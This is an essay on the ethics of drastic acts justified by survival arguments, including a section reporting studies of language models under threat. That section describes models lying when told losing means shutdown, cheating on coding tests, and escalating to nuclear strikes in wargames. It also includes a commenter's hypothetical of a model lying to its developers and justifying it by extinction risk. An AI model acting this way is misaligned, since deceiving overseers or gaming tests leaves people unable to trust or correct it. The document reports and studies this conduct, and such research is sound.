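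Human extinction would easily be serious enough for Walzer, but it would also have to be imminent. Someone who expects a dangerous technology in twenty years might reasonably object that waiting until it exists would be too late. We could instead ask whether this is the last chance to act. But twenty years would usually leave time to look for less harmful ways to prevent the danger, and to find out whether it is as bad as it looked.

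### Where the threshold lies

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to the best results. Some think that killing an innocent person is always wrong. Others, called threshold deontologists, think it is permissible when it would save enough people, so you may not kill one person to save two, but you may kill one to save a million. Many people agree with both of those judgments.

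Nobody has found a convincing way to set the threshold. If it is 1,000 lives, you may kill an innocent person to save 1,000 people but not to save 999. In 2000, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander pointed out the strange consequence that putting one more person in danger seems to make it permissible to rescue everybody. If 999 people are in danger and you push another person in with them, you reach the threshold and may kill one innocent person to save all 1,000.

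A threshold deontologist could answer that people may not create the emergency they rely on, and that many useful boundaries are vague. For example, nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man can have, but some men are clearly bald. The legal scholar Christopher Wonnell examines whether formulas should describe these limits at all, because our moral judgements change in jumps and we want people to feel they are following a rule.

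A vague boundary is more worrying when the person who wants to cross it also decides where it is. Someone already planning a drastic act will tend to conclude that enough is at stake to justify it.

A threshold deontologist also has to decide how to treat small probabilities. If an act has a one in a million chance of saving eight billion people, the threshold could be compared with all eight billion lives or with the expected number saved, which is 8,000. If we use the larger figure, almost any attempt to prevent extinction passes any threshold, however unlikely it is to work. The threshold is then no more useful than placing an unlimited value on survival. The expected number is a better measure, but people who use it still have to say how many lives are enough.

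### Fighting without hope

Requiring a reasonable prospect of success can seem cruel to victims. The philosopher Daniel Statman imagined a man called Wayne, surrounded by a murderous gang. He can shoot one or two of them, but the rest will certainly kill him. Shooting can't save his life, so it isn't necessary for saving it, and the usual rules seem to require him to surrender. Statman thought a theory with this result had to be wrong. His solution was that Wayne can still defend his honour by shooting.

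Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, considers a victim who can do no more than scratch her killer's arm. Nothing she does will delay her death or discourage future attacks. Husak thinks nearly everybody would let her scratch him, and that a principle forbidding it should be reconsidered. He also doubts that people fully accept the case as described. In real life, a victim would hope that resistance might do some good, and few people would tell her to lie still if resisting had a 1% chance of helping.

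The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, accepts that people may defend themselves even when they are unlikely to succeed. According to Husak, however, she doesn't count an act as self-defence if the victim believes it can't reduce the threat at all. She thinks the requirement of a reasonable prospect of success applies to war rather than to individual self-defence, because political leaders have authority and are responsible for other people.

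This difference makes sense given who suffers in a hopeless war. In *Against the Odds*, Lang (2024) admits that the requirement seems to favour bullies, since the stronger an invader is, the harder it is to justify resisting him. But soldiers fight under orders, and civilians will die too. Leaders shouldn't sacrifice those lives for nothing, as they may be tempted to do when gambling for resurrection.

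Suppose Wayne can fight only by throwing a grenade, which gives him a 2% chance of escape but will also kill a stranger asleep next door. If the grenade would hurt only the gang, most people would tell him to throw it. But with the stranger there, he would be killing an innocent person for a 2% chance of saving his own life. Defending his honour doesn't justify this either, because the stranger never insulted him.

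People who say that humanity should go down fighting are usually thinking of cases like Wayne's, with no stranger next door to harm. But most of the people harmed by a war or by a ban on useful medicines haven't attacked anyone. A small chance of success may justify resisting an attacker, but it can't justify doing nearly as much harm to bystanders.

### The ticking bomb

Philosophers often test rules about harm by imagining a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. The police have caught him, and torture will make him say where it is. Many people who oppose torture feel forced to make an exception, and then find it hard to say why there shouldn't be others.

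The ticking bomb case assumes that the police have the right man, that he knows where the bomb is, that torture will make him tell the truth, and that they will have time to act. Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, objects that real interrogators don't know any of this. They may have a suspect who might know something about a plot that might exist. If there is a 60% chance that he is a plotter, a 50% chance that a plotter would know the location, a 40% chance that torture would make him reveal it, and a 50% chance that there is time to defuse the bomb, torture has a 6% chance of working. It is certain to hurt him, and there is a 40% chance that he is not a plotter.

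Luban also asks whether people would really be willing to decide by the expected number of lives saved. A 1% chance of saving a thousand lives saves ten on average, so would it be right to torture nine people for that chance? A government that said yes would also need trained torturers, and it would probably use them between emergencies too.

In *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb* (2008), Luban argues that a cartoonish example can turn a moral choice into a puzzle and make people treat the unthinkable as an ordinary option. He discusses the philosopher Henry Shue's remark that "artificial cases make bad ethics". The remark is perhaps too strong, because the ticking-bomb example does show that some people's opposition to torture isn't absolute. But the example doesn't settle what they should do when they aren't sure of all the facts.

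"Only X can save us" simplifies a decision in much the same way. It leaves out the chance that the danger isn't real, that X will fail or that something else would have worked. In a later preface about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Walzer observed that the calculation favoured war only if one was optimistic about its costs, and that "we are not allowed that kind of optimism" when other people bear the risks.

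### A thousand bystanders

Suppose a government can take a step that will certainly kill 1,000 bystanders and lower the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the step would save 8,000 of them on average. However, in about 999,999 cases out of a million, the bystanders die and the step makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, starts with an expected gain of 7,000 lives. Counting future people could make the gain enormously larger. But a careful consequentialist would ask how anyone could know that the risk will fall by one in a million. If the step might instead raise the risk by that amount, the government needs to be more than 56% sure that it helps. At 55%, the expected saving is only 800 lives, fewer than the step kills. Consequentialists would also count any fear and loss of trust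 once people learned that their government was willing to do this.

Someone who thinks the right not to be killed is absolute would reject the step whatever the numbers. A threshold deontologist would want to save many more people than the step kills. The answer then depends on the ratio:

| Lives saved for each bystander killed | Smallest reduction in extinction risk that is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 million |
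| 5 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 8 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

So the step passes if the government has to save only five people for each person it kills, but fails if it has to save a hundred. Many people think five is enough in the trolley case. Many deontologists would require more lives saved per death if the government needed the bystanders' deaths as a means, and fewer if the deaths were only a side effect.

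It may also matter whether the other eight billion people want others harmed to protect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which defenders can't count the benefit to people who validly refuse it. If half of humanity refused, only 4,000 of the lives saved would count, and the step would fail even the five-to-one test.

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the act. On T. M. Scanlon's well-known version, we compare individual complaints without adding them together. If we already know who the bystanders are, each can complain that the step would certainly kill them. Everyone else can complain of at most an extra one in a million chance of dying if the government doesn't act. The bystanders have by far the strongest complaint, so the government shouldn't take the step, even if it would benefit a few billion more people.

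But suppose nobody knows who will die, and every person on Earth is equally likely to be among the thousand. Each person then takes on a one in eight million risk of being killed and avoids a one in a million risk of dying in the catastrophe, so everyone's chances of survival improve. The step now resembles a vaccine that very rarely kills, and plenty of people would accept a vaccine with those odds.

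The blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* argues against deontology using a similar case from Kacper Kowalczyk's paper *People in Suitcases*. A train is about to kill two people, and you could stop it by pushing a third off a bridge. All three are inside suitcases, and you don't know who is in which suitcase. Pushing cuts each person's chance of death from two in three to one in three, so all three have reason to want you to do it.

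Some contractualists would agree and allow the step when the victims are unknown. Others reply that a thousand particular people will still die, each losing their life to make others slightly safer. They think the victims have this complaint even if nobody knows their names. But it is hard to identify anyone whose prospects before the draw would be better if the government refused.

Drawing lots in the boat might have worked in the same way, by replacing each person's almost certain starvation with a one in four risk of being killed. But Dudley chose Parker without drawing lots, and governments considering drastic policies also usually know roughly who will suffer. Those people often have as little say as Parker had.

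## How researchers and AI systems can test a survival argument

People who are ready to harm others for the sake of survival may have made a mistake that they can't see. If a restaurant bill for two comes to £4,000, most diners assume there's a mistake before they find it. They are right to, because wrong bills are much more common than £4,000 dinners for two. An argument for a drastic step deserves the same suspicion. Many people have argued confidently for doing something terrible to prevent something worse, and few of those arguments look sound today. Acting on a mistaken argument also does more harm when the step is drastic, since a needless war kills people while a cheap but needless precaution only wastes some money.

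### Flaws in the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much an unnoticed flaw can matter. When experts calculate the risk of a catastrophe, their figure holds only if their reasoning is sound. The full calculation is:

overall risk = (chance of sound reasoning × risk if sound) + (chance of a flaw × risk if flawed)

Suppose the experts put the risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that their reasoning is flawed. If the risk in that case is one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times their estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

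One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers that suggests scientists would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many other papers contain errors that don't lead to a retraction. The background theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or someone may make an arithmetic mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

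The physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance that a particle collider would create a disastrous black hole at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of their own reasoning. This doesn't make the collider dangerous, but most of our confidence has to come from several independent arguments for its safety. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and share no assumptions, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

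Survival arguments usually include the opposite extreme claim, that catastrophe is almost certain without X. Doubt about the reasoning then lowers the estimated risk. As with the premise that only X can save us, most of our chance of survival may lie in worlds where the argument is wrong, and a drastic X may ruin some of those worlds.

The correction hardly matters for moderate risks. Ord and colleagues note that it might change a risk estimate from 10% to 10.001%, so people can't use it to dismiss every estimate they dislike.

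### When the most optimistic person acts

A mistake by one person does more damage when any member of a group can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such a group will act more often than it should, even if every member means well.

For example, five governments might each be able to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The true value of spraying is −1 on some scale of benefit, so none of them should do it. The governments estimate the value at −2.2, −1.5, −1.0, −0.5 and +0.2. These estimates average −1, which is correct, but the fifth government sprays because its own estimate is positive.

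If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each government has a 16% chance of mistaking this harmful step for a good one. The chance that at least one of them acts grows quickly with the number of governments:

| Governments able to act alone | Chance that somebody takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

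Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in these situations. A majority vote is one way to follow it. Under this rule, the five governments would approve the harmful step only 3% of the time, but they would approve it 97% of the time if its true value were +1 instead of −1. Giving each government a veto would work much less well, because all five would agree to the good step only 42% of the time.

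People who can't hold a vote can each set a higher threshold for acting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of decision-maker, and that someone who knows about it can correct for it. If each of the five governments acts only when its estimate is above +0.83, the harmful step happens 16% of the time, the same as if one government were deciding alone. The good step still happens more than 98% of the time, because only one government's estimate has to be above the threshold.

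*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that society has often benefited from people who acted without its consent, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to conformity as a general rule, but it is weaker when a mistake would be permanent, since we can't learn from an experiment that has killed everyone.

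A vote also helps less if the voters share their mistakes. Five officials who have all read the same persuasive essay may be little better than one. Copies of a language model all have the same training, so asking a second copy may not catch the first one's error. Even if a bad argument persuades only one copy in 100,000, about ten will act on it if a million copies encounter it.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

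People can look for their own mistakes with a premortem, in which they imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. *The premortem* describes an experiment, published in 2010, in which Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu using one of several methods. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons.

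Lower confidence isn't necessarily more accurate, though. A method that made people doubt every plan, even the good ones, would also lower confidence. The students' confidence also rose again when they thought of solutions, and it rose most in the premortem group. A team could therefore finish a premortem feeling reassured by fixes that nobody has tested.

Supporters of the method often cite a 1989 study as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. Even if the claim is right, someone may list more reasons and still miss the one that matters.

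To test a survival argument, people could imagine two futures. In one, they took the drastic step and the catastrophe happened anyway, perhaps because of the step. In the other, they refused and survived. Explaining how they survived without the step is a good way to find routes to survival that the argument overlooked. It can't show how likely those routes are, because an imagined success is no better evidence here than it was for the hikers at the gorge.

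### Firm limits for an AI system

Developers can decide in advance how an AI system should respond to an argument for doing something terrible. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, a document that it uses to train its Claude models. Most of it relies on Claude's judgement, but it also includes a few "hard constraints", such as never helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

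Under the constitution, Claude should keep to these limits even if it is given, or comes up with, a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one. It can grant that the argument is interesting and plausible and still refuse. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) divides the constitution into 329 behaviours that a grader can score separately, and quotes this passage in one of its examples.

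In its announcement *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that firm rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but that people or models can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. A fixed limit will therefore sometimes forbid the right action.

Whether that is a good reason to drop the limit depends partly on how often persuasive arguments are correct. Suppose that in one conversation out of a million, Claude really should cross a limit, and a model without fixed limits would recognise this 90% of the time. Another thousand contain a trick or bad reasoning, which would persuade the model 5% of the time. On average, the model would cross the limit rightly 0.9 times and wrongly 50 times, so a fixed limit would prevent about 56 wrong acts for every right one it forbade.

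The limits cover acts that could themselves cause an enormous catastrophe. If a wrong act might help somebody kill everyone, the huge value of survival is also a reason to keep the limit. Someone making a survival argument therefore can't defend crossing it just by saying that the one right act could save humanity and outweigh any number of smaller mistakes.

The people who write the limits can also be wrong. *Open problems with Claude’s constitution* quotes Anthropic's admission that parts of its current thinking may later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong". It makes sense for people to revise a bad limit through an open process, because if the model made its own exception during a conversation, nobody else could check its reasoning first.

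A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* worries about decisions that the hard constraints don't cover, which are most of the decisions Claude makes. If Anthropic's staff caught Claude lying to them, it could explain that the staff's plans were increasing the risk of extinction and that it hadn't had time to persuade them. Some of the staff might believe this, and the company might then fail to treat the lie as a warning. If a model trained only to obey had lied, the staff would at least agree that something had gone wrong. But an obedient model is dangerous too, because it would obey someone with terrible plans.

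### How language models choose under threat

Researchers have started to test what language models do when they face defeat or replacement. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline, set between 12 and 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

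At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The deadline made the biggest difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Games it won against other models | 0% | 75% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, and the simulation's random accidents turned it into all-out war.

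These results don't show what a model would do in a real crisis, or that deadlines alone make models aggressive. The deadlines came with stories, and some contained a survival argument. In one, the players read that failing to strike first "means certain destruction". In another, they read that when the alternative was national annihilation, "all options must be considered". The models may simply have accepted these claims. The rules also rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory. We can't tell how unusual the models' choices were, because there were only 21 games and no human players for comparison.

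League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result in the wargame they describe in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so we can't tell from the two studies whether the goals or the menu caused the different results.

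*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected far more data, about 380,000 answers from eight models. Some versions of its crisis questions included two extra sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and another suggesting a strategic nuclear strike. Together, these made three of the models noticeably more likely to recommend a nuclear threat or attack, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The two sentences were always added together, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from the threat to survival. The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same crisis question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

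Other researchers have threatened the model itself. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose an object from a short list and answer questions about it. They made several copies of the conversation and asked about a different object in each. A model that answered "no" in every copy must have lied at least once. None of the three models lied this way in the ordinary game. When the researchers said that losing would mean immediate shutdown, Qwen-3-235B lied in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27%, but GPT-4o never did.

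*AM-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and 35 workplace scenarios, likewise found that threats to a model or its goals tended to produce more misconduct than other threats. There was almost no misconduct when the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity.

Some models that seem to want to survive may be continuing a story in which a threatened character would lie. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), adding one sentence that told the model it was a player in a simulation game markedly changed how some models behaved. Such sensitivity to wording makes it hard to tell whether the models have a survival instinct.

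Threats don't always change a model's behavior, either. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. Some of the models also read that they had failed repeatedly or would face shutdown, but this pressure had no reliable effect across 600 attempts. Two Claude models never cheated, while the other three models cheated in 65% to 86% of attempts.

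GPT-5.6 cheated most often of the five models, although it had never chosen a shortcut when the researchers described a similar dilemma and asked what it would do. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's account of how it would behave. When the researchers made the instructions clearer by adding a sentence saying that they took priority over the tests, seven models made 280 further attempts and none of them cheated.

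### A test in seven steps

Someone who finds a survival argument persuasive can check it in this order:

1. Write down exactly what X is, what harm it will do and who will bear that harm.
2. List ways to survive without X, including a later or milder version of it.
3. Estimate the chance of survival with X and without it.
4. Count the assumptions behind those estimates, and work out how likely they are to be true together.
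5. Include the worlds that X would ruin as well as those it would save.
6. Ask whether waiting, or taking a step you can undo, would keep the option open.
7. Ask who else should decide.

An AI system can follow the same steps, but it should give the result to people and let them decide whether to act. Someone may have planted a false premise in its instructions, and other copies of it may be making the same mistake.

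Suppose a laboratory has just trained a powerful model and planned an eight-week safety evaluation, but a less careful rival has nearly finished a similar model. Some of the staff argue that humanity will survive only if a careful laboratory stays ahead of its rivals, so the laboratory should skip the evaluation and release the model now.

X is the release of an untested model. Most of the people it puts at risk don't work at the laboratory and haven't agreed to it. Humanity could also survive without X, because the laboratory might keep its lead anyway, the rival's model might be safe, or the two companies might agree to wait. The staff therefore have to compare the chances of survival with and without X.

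If the model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and releasing a flawed model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, then skipping the evaluation carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. The evaluation would catch 80% of flaws, which the laboratory could fix, cutting the risk to 0.4%. However, it would raise the rival's chance of taking the lead from 10% to 50%.

The staff think that a lead for the rival would add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Simply adding the risks is accurate enough when they are this small:

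risk if they skip the evaluation = 2% + 10% × 10 points = 3%

risk if they do the evaluation = 0.4% + 50% × 10 points = 5.4%

On these figures, skipping the evaluation is safer. It ruins the 1.6% of worlds where the evaluation would have caught a fatal flaw, but saves the 4% where the rival would have taken the lead and caused a catastrophe.

But the figure of 10 points assumes that the rival will release its model without testing it properly and that nobody will be able to put things right afterwards. Suppose the staff are 60% sure of each assumption, the two are independent, and the rival's lead adds no danger unless both are true. The chance that both are true is 36%, so the lead adds only 3.6 points on average. The risk is now 2.4% if they skip the evaluation and 2.2% if they do it, so the evaluation is slightly safer.

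The laboratory could also run a shorter test. Say that two weeks of testing would catch 60% of flaws and give the rival a 20% chance of taking the lead. The best choice then depends on how dangerous that lead would be:

| Risk added by a rival lead | Skip the evaluation | Two-week test | Full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 3.6 points | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 10 points | 3.0% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
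| 15 points | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.9% |

The two-week test is the safest choice if the rival's lead would add between about 1.3 and 12 points. It also lets the staff keep testing if the rival runs into delays, whereas they may not be able to take back a model once they have released it.

Skipping the evaluation is the safest choice only if the rival's lead would add more than 12 points. The staff shouldn't decide that alone, because they would profit from an early release and may know little about the rival's plans. They also need to consider how the rival would react. If the rival cut back its own testing after hearing that the laboratory had skipped the evaluation, and this added just half a point to the risk, the two-week test would be safer even in the bottom row of the table.

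The rival's staff may be making the same argument about this laboratory. If a regulator, or an outside evaluator that both companies trusted, could get them both to run the two-week test, each would have less reason to fear the other's lead.
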